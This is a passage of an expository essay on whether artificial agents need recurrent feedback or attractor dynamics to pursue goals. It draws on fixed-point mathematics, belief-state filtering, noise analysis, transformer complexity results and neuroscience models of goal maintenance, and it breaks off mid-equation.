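# Do artificial agents need recurrent or attractor dynamics to pursue goals?

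## What goal-directed processing, recurrence and attractors are

An agent pursues a goal when it acts to bring about a particular outcome, often long after the information that set the goal has disappeared from its input. Many neuroscientists use attractors to explain how brains do this. Attractors are stable patterns of activity that a network with feedback connections settles into and stays in until something pushes it out. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, count the theory among the great successes of systems neuroscience. Artificial agents now navigate, play games and carry out long tasks too. Some use recurrent networks, which have feedback connections, and others use feedforward networks, whose signals pass once through a fixed sequence of layers. Whether such agents need recurrence to pursue goals and whether they need attractors are separate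 questions, because a system can have feedback without having any stable state that stores information.

### Goal-directed processing

Psychologists studying animals were the first to face the problem of defining goal-directed action. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes in both the causal link between the action and its consequence and the value of that consequence. Separate experiments test each criterion. To test the first, experimenters teach an animal to press a lever for food, then deliver the same food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* treats as evidence that it had learned what pressing leads to.

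*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that tested whether animals' actions depend on the value of the outcome. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward, and Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they were returned to the lever with no reward on offer, animals with moderate training pressed less. Withholding the reward matters because an animal that received the now disgusting food after each press could learn from that to stop. One that presses less without such feedback must be using some representation of the outcome. If an animal keeps pressing regardless, it seems to be acting out of habit, responding to the situation without reference to what follows.

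Failing the devaluation test proves less than passing it, because an animal can fail for reasons other than habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that a confused or forgetful animal also keeps pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters who fail to devalue the outcome properly will mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

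Neither criterion mentions time, which is why recurrence matters here. *A Neurodynamical Model for Working Memory* adopts a definition of working memory as the ability to hold goal-related information for a while and use it to guide coming actions. Adding this to the psychologists' criteria gives a definition with four testable parts: the agent represents an outcome, the representation governs its choice of action, the representation persists through delays and distractions, and another can replace it when circumstances change. The last two requirements are in tension, because a memory that nothing can disturb can't be updated.

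In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied tests of this kind to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. So the goal governed most, but not all, of the agent's behaviour. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were.

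That covers only part of the definition. Arghal and colleagues let the agent see the whole grid at every step, partly to keep memory out of the experiment, so it didn't have to carry information from one step to the next. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the agent uses it. Testing for use requires changing the internal activity and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Behaviour alone is also unreliable evidence, because an agent that misses its target may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it.

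*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor mechanism gives an objective measure of goal-directedness. This is a serious objection to claims that a system really has goals. It is a weaker objection to comparisons between systems, such as whether an agent with feedback still takes the right turning after a hundred steps when an agent without feedback does not.

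### States, fixed points and attractors

The state of a network is the set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. Write h(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the input. A recurrent network follows an update rule

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)).

A feedforward network has no h: its output depends on the current input alone.

When the input is held constant at u, a fixed point is a state h* that the rule leaves unchanged, so h* = F(h*, u). It is stable if small displacements from it die out. One step after a small displacement d, the displacement is roughly Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to h at the fixed point. After n steps it is roughly Jⁿd. This shrinks toward zero if all the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain special directions, are smaller than 1 in size. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, some displacements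 grow. A saddle is a fixed point with both stable and unstable directions.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the network returns after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends up there. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or surface of neighbouring stable states, which can hold a graded quantity such as a compass heading. Khona and Fiete explain that the network corrects noise that pushes the state off the line but not noise that pushes it along the line, so the stored value drifts and its variance grows in proportion to elapsed time. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states around which the network keeps travelling, and it can also attract nearby states.

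Control engineers often want the opposite of a choice between attractors. In a contracting system any two states that receive the same inputs grow ever closer. The definition in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) requires that

|hₐ(t) − h_b(t)| ≤ τ αᵗ |hₐ(0) − h_b(0)|

for every pair of starting states a and b, with τ a positive constant and α between 0 and 1. Such a system cannot have two fixed points under one constant input, because the distance between them would never change and contraction forces it to zero. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, give the positive half of the result: a strongly contracting system whose rule does not vary has exactly one stable fixed point and approaches it from everywhere. In *BoBDeLaN* (2026) this is a design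 aim. The recurrent part of a robot controller contracts, so that its arbitrary starting state soon stops mattering.

Contraction also weakens an agent's memory of a goal cue. Suppose two copies of a contracting agent see different cues at the first step and identical observations afterwards. Their states differ after the cue, but the difference then shrinks exponentially.

### A two-state memory worked through

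One unit is enough to show most of this. Let

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1. The rule is a special case of one that De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, use to introduce a new kind of memory unit. With no input, the fixed points solve h = tanh(2h), and there are three: 0, and roughly +0.96 and −0.96 (0.9575 to four places). The derivative at a fixed point is 2(1 − h²). At 0 it equals 2, so small deviations double at each step and the point is unstable. At the outer points it is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to a sixth of its size at each step. Every positive starting value ends at +0.96 and every negative one at −0.96.

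If the unit starts in the lower state and receives an input u for a single step, its next state is tanh(u − 1.915), which is positive only if u exceeds about 1.9. An input of 2 moves the unit to +0.08, and with no further input it climbs through 0.17, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.81 towards 0.96. An input of 1.8 moves it only to −0.11, and it then returns to the lower state. A brief input therefore changes what the unit stores only if it is large enough.

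Whether an input flips the unit depends on its duration as well as its size. An input of 0.6, less than a third of the one-step threshold, flips the unit if it lasts twelve steps. Any constant input above about 0.53 eliminates the lower stable state, so the unit moves toward the upper one. A weak distraction that persists can therefore flip the unit even if a much stronger but brief one would not.

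A leaky memory, h(t+1) = 0.95h(t), has one fixed point, at 0, and contracts with α = 0.95. It keeps about 8% of its initial value after 50 steps and about 0.6% after 100. De Geeter and colleagues call this fading memory, in contrast to the persistent memory of a unit with two stable states.

The leaky unit, however, preserves the relative size of its starting values. If it starts at 0.4 rather than 0.2, its state remains twice as large throughout, whereas the tanh unit sends both values to +0.96 and keeps only the sign. Without noise, the leaky unit's state also never loses its sign, so a later stage could amplify that state at any time. Whether a fading memory is good enough depends on how long the task lasts and how much noise there is.

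### Attractors that outlast their input

With an added input, the leaky unit follows h(t+1) = 0.95h(t) + 0.05u(t). If the input is constant, the unit has a stable state at h = u and returns to it after a nudge. If the input is removed, the state decays to zero. Recovery from a nudge is therefore poor evidence of memory, because the input may be maintaining the state. Khona and Fiete ask instead whether the states persist after tuned input is removed, meaning input that favours some of the candidate states over others. A steady background drive that favours none of them may remain.

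Trained networks can contain attractors and other fixed points, some of which exist only under a particular input while others remain after the input ends. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained one network to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input specified. They found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, which existed only under the input for that frequency. They trained another network, with 1,000 units, to store the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. It had eight attractors, one for each combination of signs, which remained when the pulses ended. A pulse on one channel could change only that channel's stored sign.

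The number of stable responses can also change with the input while the connections stay the same. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, call this number the echo index and prove that sufficiently large inputs reduce it to one. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example with two stable points under one input and one under another. Whether a network has several attractors therefore depends on the input it is receiving. If an agent sees an instruction at every step, the instruction itself can keep the agent in the right state, so we have to remove it to find out whether the agent has stored anything.

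### Where an agent can have a loop

In the most familiar loop, the network's state at one moment of its interaction with the world feeds into its state at the next. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) uses a task that calls for such a loop. An agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze sees a cue that tells it which way the treasure lies. Along the corridor it observes only that it has not yet reached the junction, where it must choose a direction. The task is partially observable, meaning that the current observation does not tell the agent everything it needs to act well. A feedforward agent that receives only the current observation has to guess which way to turn.

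A loop over depth applies the same layers repeatedly to one input before the network gives an answer, as in the looped language models that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) study in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*. Such a loop does not by itself carry anything over to the next moment. It may not even add memory of its starting state. De Geeter and colleagues note that if a unit has one stable state for every input and runs until it converges, its input-output function is like that of an ordinary layer without feedback.

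Language models can also loop through their own text, because the words they write become part of their input. This can happen even when the model's layers contain no cycle. The recurrent networks that Ceni and colleagues study also feed their last output back in. The stability calculation for these networks adds the output connections to the internal ones in an "effective recurrent matrix", so the route the feedback takes matters little to the mathematics. Text differs in that new words don't replace old ones, which remain part of the input for as long as the model can still read them.

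Finally, an agent forms a loop with the world, because its actions change what it observes next. Gokhale and colleagues consider a system that is unstable when left alone and a controller that computes each action from the system's current state. The controller needs no memory, yet the system and controller together have a stable fixed point at the target. The attractor is a property of the two combined, while the goal is encoded in the controller's fixed formula. If the sensors show only part of the system's state, Gokhale and colleagues add an observer, a component that estimates the rest. This reintroduces recurrence over time, because the observer has a changing state of its own.

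### Four claims about necessity and use

The weakest claim is that goal-directed processing needs some kind of loop. Any agent that acts on a world it can observe already forms a loop with that world, so the claim is only interesting for loops over time, over depth or through text. One alternative to recurrence over time is a feedforward network that receives all past observations at every step.

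A stronger claim is that an agent needs multiple stable states. Khona and Fiete call recurrent attractor dynamics indispensable for persistent activity in the brain, and De Geeter and colleagues argue that networks with a single stable state cannot keep information indefinitely. These points imply that an agent needs multiple stable states only if it must hold its goal through persistent activity or keep it indefinitely. There are other ways to keep a goal, and most tasks end. A leaky memory that retains 8% of its original signal at step 50 may still be readable.

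Stable states could also be useful or efficient without being necessary, though the early evidence for this is mixed. Lambrechts and colleagues gave recurrent networks more reachable attractors before training and found that this greatly improved long-term memory but sometimes reduced precision. De Geeter and colleagues built a two-state unit that kept information well. Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* that this unit lagged behind other recurrent networks on complex tasks, and they set out to improve it.

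The last claim is that training tends to produce stable states even when nobody designs them in. The eight attractors in Sussillo and Barak's network arose this way, and Lambrechts and colleagues found that networks began to learn long-memory tasks only as their stable states multiplied. But training does not always succeed. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult*, showed why the standard learning method struggles more as the span to remember grows. Training can also produce short-term memory without stable points. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, who checked their theory on 35,000 trained networks, identify two other mechanisms, limit cycles and regions where the state moves very slowly. Finding an attractor in a trained network is evidence about what training produces, but it doesn't show whether a network without one could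 have done the same job.

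## What mathematics says about the need for loops and stable states

For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network, one without loops, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs on tasks of limited length. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this equivalence against theories of consciousness on which systems with feedback are conscious and feedforward systems never are. They argue that because the two networks behave identically, no experiment on behaviour could show that one is conscious and the other is not. The equivalence also applies to networks that pursue goals, whether or not the argument about consciousness succeeds.

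### Unfolding a loop into layers

Unfolding a recurrent network that follows the rule h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)) means making one copy of the network for each time step. The first copy computes h(1) from the starting state and the first input, then passes it to the second copy, which combines it with the second input, and so on. The nth copy computes the same state that the recurrent network reaches after n steps, but no signal returns to a unit it has already passed through.

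Unfolding a recurrent network of 1,000 units over 10,000 steps takes 10 million units, because each step needs its own copy of the network. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks generally need many more neurons than their recurrent equivalents, with image recognition as an exception, and suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull. Unfolding doesn't have to increase the number of connection weights to be learned, since the copies can share one set.

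The equivalence fails when there is no limit on time. A feedforward network that takes in the last n inputs must respond identically to any two histories that differ only in earlier inputs, whereas the two-state unit described earlier may still be in its upper state because of a pulse that arrived long ago. However large n is, the feedforward network fails in a slightly longer corridor. Even within the limit, unfolding the loop doesn't remove the need for memory, because either a record outside the network or the copies themselves must hold past inputs until the network uses them.

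Behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal whether an agent has a loop, so *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) measures internal activity directly. Its control experiment compared recurrent and feedforward networks that differed only in architecture and were matched for accuracy. A measure of how slowly a network's own activity decays distinguished the two types, most clearly when no input followed the evidence.

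### Memory passed along a chain

The simplest memory without a loop is a chain of N units in which each unit copies the one before it:

x₁(t+1) = u(t), xₖ₊₁(t+1) = xₖ(t).

In a chain of N units without feedback, a brief pulse moves one unit along at each step and leaves after N steps. A readout that adds up all the units stays at 1 for those N steps and then drops to 0, so an observer would see persistent activity. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (Goldman, 2009) showed that such a chain can produce persistent activity, which earlier work had suggested needs positive feedback. It also showed that a suitably tuned chain can add up its inputs.

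A pulse keeps its full size until it runs off the end of the chain, even though all the eigenvalues of the chain's matrix J are zero, because eigenvalues describe only the long run. Chains are hard to recognise from recordings because small estimation errors can move these eigenvalues far from zero. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* applied its eigenvalue estimate to an artificial chain and got about 0.5 instead of zero. An error of size ε in estimating a chain of K stages moves its eigenvalues by about ε^(1/K), so with 20 stages an error of one part in a million is enough to produce 0.5.

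Some recurrent networks also function as feedforward chains. Goldman showed that activity in these networks passes through a sequence of patterns, each spread over many units, and never returns to an earlier pattern. Recurrent wiring therefore does not prove that a memory relies on feedback.

Noise limits the useful length of a chain. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) found that a network of N neurons can hold a memory trace for a time of order N at best, and of order √N if its units saturate. To see where these limits come from, suppose each stage multiplies the signal by a gain g and adds fresh noise of variance s². At stage k the squared signal is g²ᵏ, and the noise variance is s²(1 + g² + … + g²ᵏ). With a gain of 1, their ratio is 1/(s²(k+1)), which falls at every stage. With a gain of 1.1, it levels off at about 0.17/s², because the signal grows as fast as the accumulated noise. Adding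 the ratios over all the stages gives the totals in Ganguli's lecture slides: a constant for gains below 1, log N for a gain of exactly 1, and N for gains above 1.

A signal that grows by 10% per stage is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 stages, and real units would saturate before reaching that level. A network can avoid saturation by spreading the signal over more units at each successive stage, but this uses up units faster. If stage k has k units, for example, 10,000 units make only about 140 stages.

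Khona and Fiete accept that a few feedforward steps can correct errors and retrieve a stored memory from part of its content. For example, if the two-state unit is unfolded into layers that each apply tanh(2h), each layer shrinks a small disturbance from a stable state to a sixth of its size. But they deny that such steps can replace recurrence in persistent activity. They must be right about activity that lasts without limit after the input ends, because any signal leaves a chain of N stages after N steps.

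If the last unit of the chain is connected back to the first, the pulse circulates forever. But the ring has no stable state that represents the pulse, because any disturbance also circulates forever. So unlimited memory requires a loop, but without noise it does not require an attractor that stores the information.

### What an agent has to remember

As in the T-shaped maze, an agent needs memory when the same observation requires different actions after different histories. It is enough for the agent to remember what decision theorists call the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done.

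Write b(t) for the list of these probabilities. Let T be the matrix of probabilities with which the agent's latest action moves the world from each state to each other state, and let e(y) list the probability of the new observation y in each state. Bayes' rule gives

b(t+1) = e(y) ∘ T b(t) / Z,

where ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry and Z is the number that makes the result add up to 1. The agent first predicts where the world has gone and then reweights the prediction by how well each state explains what it sees. In the maze it starts with probabilities of 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right. A cue that points left and is correct 90% of the time changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The corridor looks the same in both cases, so the probabilities stay there until the junction. A second cue of equal reliability, pointing right, would return them to 0.5 each.

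*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) builds on the standard result that the belief state is sufficient for optimal decisions, so an agent that carries it forward can discard the history. A goal given once, in an instruction that then disappears, can be treated as a part of the hidden state that never changes. The agent may not need the full belief. In the maze, it needs only one bit, recording which side is more likely.

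Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, so recurrence over time is the natural way to implement it. But an agent with a complete record of its observations and actions could compute the same belief from that whole record at every step. Under partial observability, an agent needs memory, but that memory doesn't necessarily have to be a recurrent state.

### A linear memory without separate attractors

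Bayes' rule is not linear, yet linear recurrent networks have done well as memories for trained agents. Zhao and colleagues set out to explain why. If w is the logarithm of the belief, apart from the scaling by Z, the update becomes

w(t+1) = log(T exp(w(t))) + log e(y).

The evidence now adds instead of multiplying, but the first term is still nonlinear. Suppose, however, that each state of the world leads to exactly one next state and that no two states lead to the same one. T then merely reorders the entries of the list, so it is a permutation matrix P. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving

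w(t+1) = P w(t) + log e(y).

A linear memory can therefore carry the exact log-beliefs for as long as the task lasts. In the maze, the treasure never moves, so the memory only has to add up the evidence. A cue that is 90% reliable makes the two entries differ by log 9, about 2.2, and the corridor doesn't change that difference. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this result for deterministic worlds in which different states can merge, but in that version the nonlinear function that prepares the input needs the time step and several recent observations.

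If the world occasionally jumps to an unexpected state, perfect memory becomes a handicap, because evidence from before the jump is misleading. For a world that deviates from a deterministic pattern at a small rate ε, Zhao and colleagues use a filter that slowly forgets:

w(t+1) = (1 − δ) P w(t) + δ log e(y).

When δ is a small enough multiple of 1/log(1/ε), the long-run probability of picking the wrong state is provably at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), plus smaller terms. The filter relies mainly on roughly the last 1/δ steps, a number proportional to log(1/ε), and the chance that a jump occurred within that window is of order ε log(1/ε). The value of ε log(1/ε) is about 0.046 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.007 when ε is 0.001. The error of the best possible filter shrinks at the same rate, though the constants may differ. In a small game on a ring of 12 positions, where moves sometimes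 slipped or overshot, agents that used the forgetful filter as their memory quickly learned to score well, though agents that received the exact belief scored best.

Neither filter can have two isolated attractors, because both are linear. If two different states are fixed points of a linear rule under the same input, every state on the straight line through them is also a fixed point. The memory contracts when all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, as in the forgetful filter. The eigenvalues of P are all exactly 1 in size, so the exact filter keeps whatever enters it, including errors.

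The theorem on deterministic worlds shows that acting optimally on remembered information does not always require several stable states. The filter still relies on a loop, because it feeds its own state back at every step. Both theorems also assume exact arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues construct the filters from knowledge of the environment, so the proofs show that a suitable memory exists but not that training will produce it. The theorem on occasional jumps also requires that different states eventually produce different patterns of observations. A goal cue that appears once, before a long uninformative corridor, violates this condition. The forgetful filter's trace of such a cue fades as (1 − δ)ᵗ, like the leaky unit's, while the exact filter's trace does not fade.

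### Noise and the case for stable states

Suppose a memory stores a cue as +1 or −1 and keeps its value from step to step, h(t+1) = h(t), but each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors accumulate as a random walk, so the total error after t steps has a standard deviation of 0.1√t. The sign is wrong in about 2% of runs after 25 steps, 16% after 100 and 31% after 400.

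The two-state unit with the same noise removes about five-sixths of any small error at the next step. Its error stays at around 0.1 however many steps pass, and noise would flip it less than once in a billion steps. This protection depends on the noise being small compared with the distance between the states. If the noise were three times as large, the unit would flip every few hundred steps.

Khona and Fiete describe the extreme case of a network in which every state is neutrally stable, which could add up its inputs but would have no protection against noise. A continuous attractor with few dimensions also drifts, but much less than such a network. If N units receive independent noise and the stored quantity has K dimensions, the variance of the drift after time t is proportional to Kt/N.

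Feedback can give lasting memory to a circuit whose memory would otherwise fade, even when there is noise. Maass, Joshi and Sontag (2007), in *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits*, took model cortical circuits with rapidly fading memory and fed the output of a few trained neurons back into them. They proved that without noise such a circuit can carry out any digital or analog computation on inputs that vary over time. With noise, it can still perform a large class of tasks that need lasting memory.

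The argument from noise is weaker for artificial agents than for brains. A network on a digital computer has only small rounding errors, although distracting inputs and badly adjusted weights can also disturb its memory. An agent that keeps receiving informative observations can also let old errors fade along with old evidence. Attractors are most useful to an agent that sees its goal cue once and must remember it for a long time under constant disturbance.

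Isolated stable points also make learning harder. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network according to how much a small change in an early state would alter a later result. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) show in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* that isolated stable points make this influence vanish even though the stored information survives. In the two-state unit, the influence shrinks by a factor of 0.17 per step, so about two parts in 100 million remain after ten steps. Training therefore gets almost no signal about how to respond to a cue that the unit can remember indefinitely.

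### The fragility of continuous attractors

A continuous attractor can hold a graded goal, such as a direction to travel in, only if feedback cancels the natural decay of activity exactly. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other. With a parameter c for the strength of inhibition, their equations are

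dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − c x₂]₊, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − c x₁]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. When c is exactly 1, every non-negative pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, and the difference x₁ − x₂ can hold any value from −1 to 1. In general the difference changes at a rate of −(1 − c) times itself. At c = 0.99 it decays, and the line of fixed points gives way to a single stable one. At c = 1.01 it grows until one unit is on and the other is off. Almost any small change to a continuous attractor destroys it in some such way. In a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's compass, small random changes to the connections left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points where there had been a continuous ring.

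Ságodi and colleagues reply that the damage usually takes effect slowly. At c = 0.99, the sum x₁ + x₂ returns to its proper value within about half a unit of time, while the difference takes about 100 units to fade. A theorem by Fenichel guarantees this pattern for small changes if the original attractor is bounded and the network pulls strongly towards it. A nearby surface of the same shape, called a slow manifold, remains after the change. The state is still drawn to this surface, but drifts slowly along it. The average memory error after time t is at most t times the highest speed on the surface. If the speed never exceeds 0.001, the average error after 100 units of time is at most 0.1. The team also found slow manifolds in recurrent networks they had trained to remember angles.

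Over longer periods, the error in the stored angle depends on what remains of the ring. If stable points and saddles alternate around it, the network effectively rounds the angle to a nearby stable point. If the ring has become a limit cycle, the state keeps moving and the error can eventually reach half a circle.

*Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks* (Mo, 2026) proves, under stated conditions, that a defect's effect depends on its location as well as its size. A defect of size ε that acts directly along the stored quantity changes that quantity's decay rate in proportion to ε. If the defect acts only by leaking into strongly corrected directions and back, the change is proportional to ε². Mo also warns that a stored value can drift steadily while its long-run growth rate, a common measure of stability, remains zero. Noise blurs the value even in a perfectly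 tuned network.

Other proposals avoid fine-tuning. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) describes a family of networks that organise themselves into a state with many surfaces for storing graded values, without precise parameters or symmetries. Park and colleagues propose storing information in oscillations. A limit cycle, which is a stable repeating oscillation, survives small changes to the network, and so do the learning signals that travel along it. They conjecture that only periodic attractors and quasi-periodic ones, which combine several unrelated rhythms, have both properties. Noise can still make the stored phase drift, and Ságodi and colleagues note that reading it out may require a nonlinear decoder.

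### Problems that take many steps in a row

An agent may have a complete record of its past and still be unable to work out what follows from it. For example, it might have to say which of five cups hides a ball after a long list of shuffles. A recurrent network can process one shuffle per step. The exact linear filter would be enough if it applied a different permutation for each shuffle. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, passes the whole list through the same number of layers however long it is.

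Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve if their gates can count how many inputs are on. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and the cup problem is among the hardest problems in it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most specialists believe, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the cup problem at every length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first proofs of limits on multi-layer transformers that do not depend on an unproven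 conjecture.

These limits concern inputs of unbounded length. For any particular length, a network with enough layers can do the job, as unfolding implies.

A language model can get past the limits by writing down intermediate steps, such as the ball's position after each shuffle, and reading them back. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reviews a proof that T written steps let a fixed-depth transformer simulate any circuit with T gates. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, transformers can solve any problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to a result cited in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). With no limit on written steps,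 they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that such proofs typically use the written text to record the machine's state and tape contents.

Applying the same layers repeatedly has a similar effect. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that finite-state problems, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, need only a number of repetitions proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looping can also reproduce any deterministic written reasoning in as many iterations as the reasoning has steps. Text has an advantage in memory because each written word adds to what the model can consult, as *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) emphasises.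 A loop that compresses its work into a fixed-size state gains no space by running longer.

Experiments agree with the theory about when extra steps help. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that written reasoning helped only on benchmarks built from P-complete problems, which theorists believe are inherently sequential, and not on problems in TC⁰. An agent whose next action follows easily from its goal and observations may therefore gain little from a loop over depth or through text.

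The proofs about looping and written steps do not depend on the loop settling into a stable state. Once a loop reaches a fixed point, repeating it changes nothing, so a network that uses repetition to work through a long calculation has to keep changing its state until the calculation is finished.

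## Attractor models of goals in the brain, and the experiments that test them

A monkey that watches an experimenter hide food can wait behind a screen and then reach for the right place. In 1971 Fuster and Alexander, and separately Kubota and Niki, reported that neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fire faster during such waits. Attractor models explain this persistent firing by supposing that groups of neurons excite one another, so the firing continues after a brief cue has started it. But a waiting monkey may also be preparing a movement or expecting a reward, and the firing was later found to reflect more than memory. Later modellers have specified more exactly whether the stable pattern of firing represents a choice, a goal, an intention or a place to go.

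### A circuit that chooses

Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, modelled a task in which monkeys judge what they see and report it with an eye movement. Neurons in the parietal cortex gradually fire faster as the monkey watches, keep firing through a delay, and signal its choice even when the choice is wrong. In the model, two groups of neurons each favour one answer. Each group excites itself and also drives inhibitory cells that suppress the other group. Wang found that this arrangement amplifies the difference between the two inputs until one group wins, and the winner's self-excitation can then hold the choice in memory.

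The circuit of two mutually inhibiting units described earlier shows this amplification. If the inhibition c is 1.5, the difference between the units grows at a rate of 0.5 times itself. A lead of 0.01 grows to about 0.5 in eight units of time, and the losing unit then receives almost no drive. In a brain, the time this takes depends on the receptors at the excitatory synapses. Currents through NMDA receptors last roughly 100 milliseconds, so eight units would take 0.8 seconds. Currents through the faster AMPA receptors last perhaps 5 milliseconds, so the decision would be over in 0.04 seconds, before the animal had gathered much evidence. *A recurrent network mechanism of time integration in perceptual decisions* (2006) reduced the network to two variables and found that it gathered evidence robustly if NMDA receptors provided most of the self-excitation.

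Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making Are Explained by Bistable Attractor Dynamics* that the same kind of two-node network can gather evidence, categorise it or remember a decision, depending on how it is set up. They used such networks to explain how silencing part of the frontal cortex affected rats' choices. This work and Wang's show that attractors can account for recordings and behaviour, but not that every system that makes such choices needs them.

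### Goals as patterns whose parts support each other

The two groups in Wang's network represent answers, not outcomes that the animal wants. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) defines a goal as a pattern that links an emotionally meaningful outcome, the perceptions needed to judge progress, and a plan of action. *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (O'Reilly, 2020) assigns these parts to different regions of the frontal lobes. The orbitofrontal cortex tracks the outcome, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds the plan, and the anterior cingulate cortex evaluates whether the outcome is worth what it takes to get it.

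A simulated rat called Emery forages in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places, any of which may turn out to be bad. On each run it has two needs, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins. Its simulated brain regions exchange signals until they settle on the target that best fits its needs, expectations and costs together. A simulated ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, then locks in this pattern of activity, which persists while Emery pursues the target. In O'Reilly's wider account, the basal ganglia can also reject a candidate, and then a new plan emerges for the regions to evaluate.

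Networks that settle in this way follow a principle from Hopfield's work on memory. Let each unit sᵢ be +1 or −1, let wᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between units i and j, the same in both directions, and define the energy

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

If each unit in turn takes the sign of its total input, E can fall but never rise, so the network must settle into a stable state. For example, three units joined by connections of strength 1 could stand for "water", "go left" and "worth the effort". E is −3 when all three are in the same state and +1 when one differs. If a disturbance switches off "go left" while the other two are on, they switch it back on. Emery's units have graded activity, but the same kind of mutual support keeps its goal active. The spacetime attractor, a later model, applies settling to planning.

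O'Reilly argues that because active goals are stable, people find it hard to stop pursuing one, even if they no longer value the outcome much, and so they are cautious when they choose a goal. This explains both putting off a difficult paper and playing a dull computer game for hours. It also complicates the devaluation test, because an animal whose active goal was too stable would keep pressing the lever for food it no longer wanted, and an experimenter could mistake this for habit.

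O'Reilly says that the brain must process goals one at a time to be flexible, but this claim is about serial processing, not attractors. The 2014 paper presents its simulation as showing that the proposed mechanism is sufficient. O'Reilly also cites evidence that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impairs an animal's ability to adapt when outcomes change suddenly. This supports the region's role in representing outcomes, but the region could represent them without settling into a stable state.

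### Intentions as stable peaks

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, do argue that stability is required. An agent's sensors are noisy, the world disturbs its movements, and other mental states compete with the current one, so they conclude that an intention must be able to resist change. Their framework, dynamic field theory, represents an intention as a peak of activity over a dimension such as colour or location. The activity u at each point x follows

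τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + Σ sᵢ(x,t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′,

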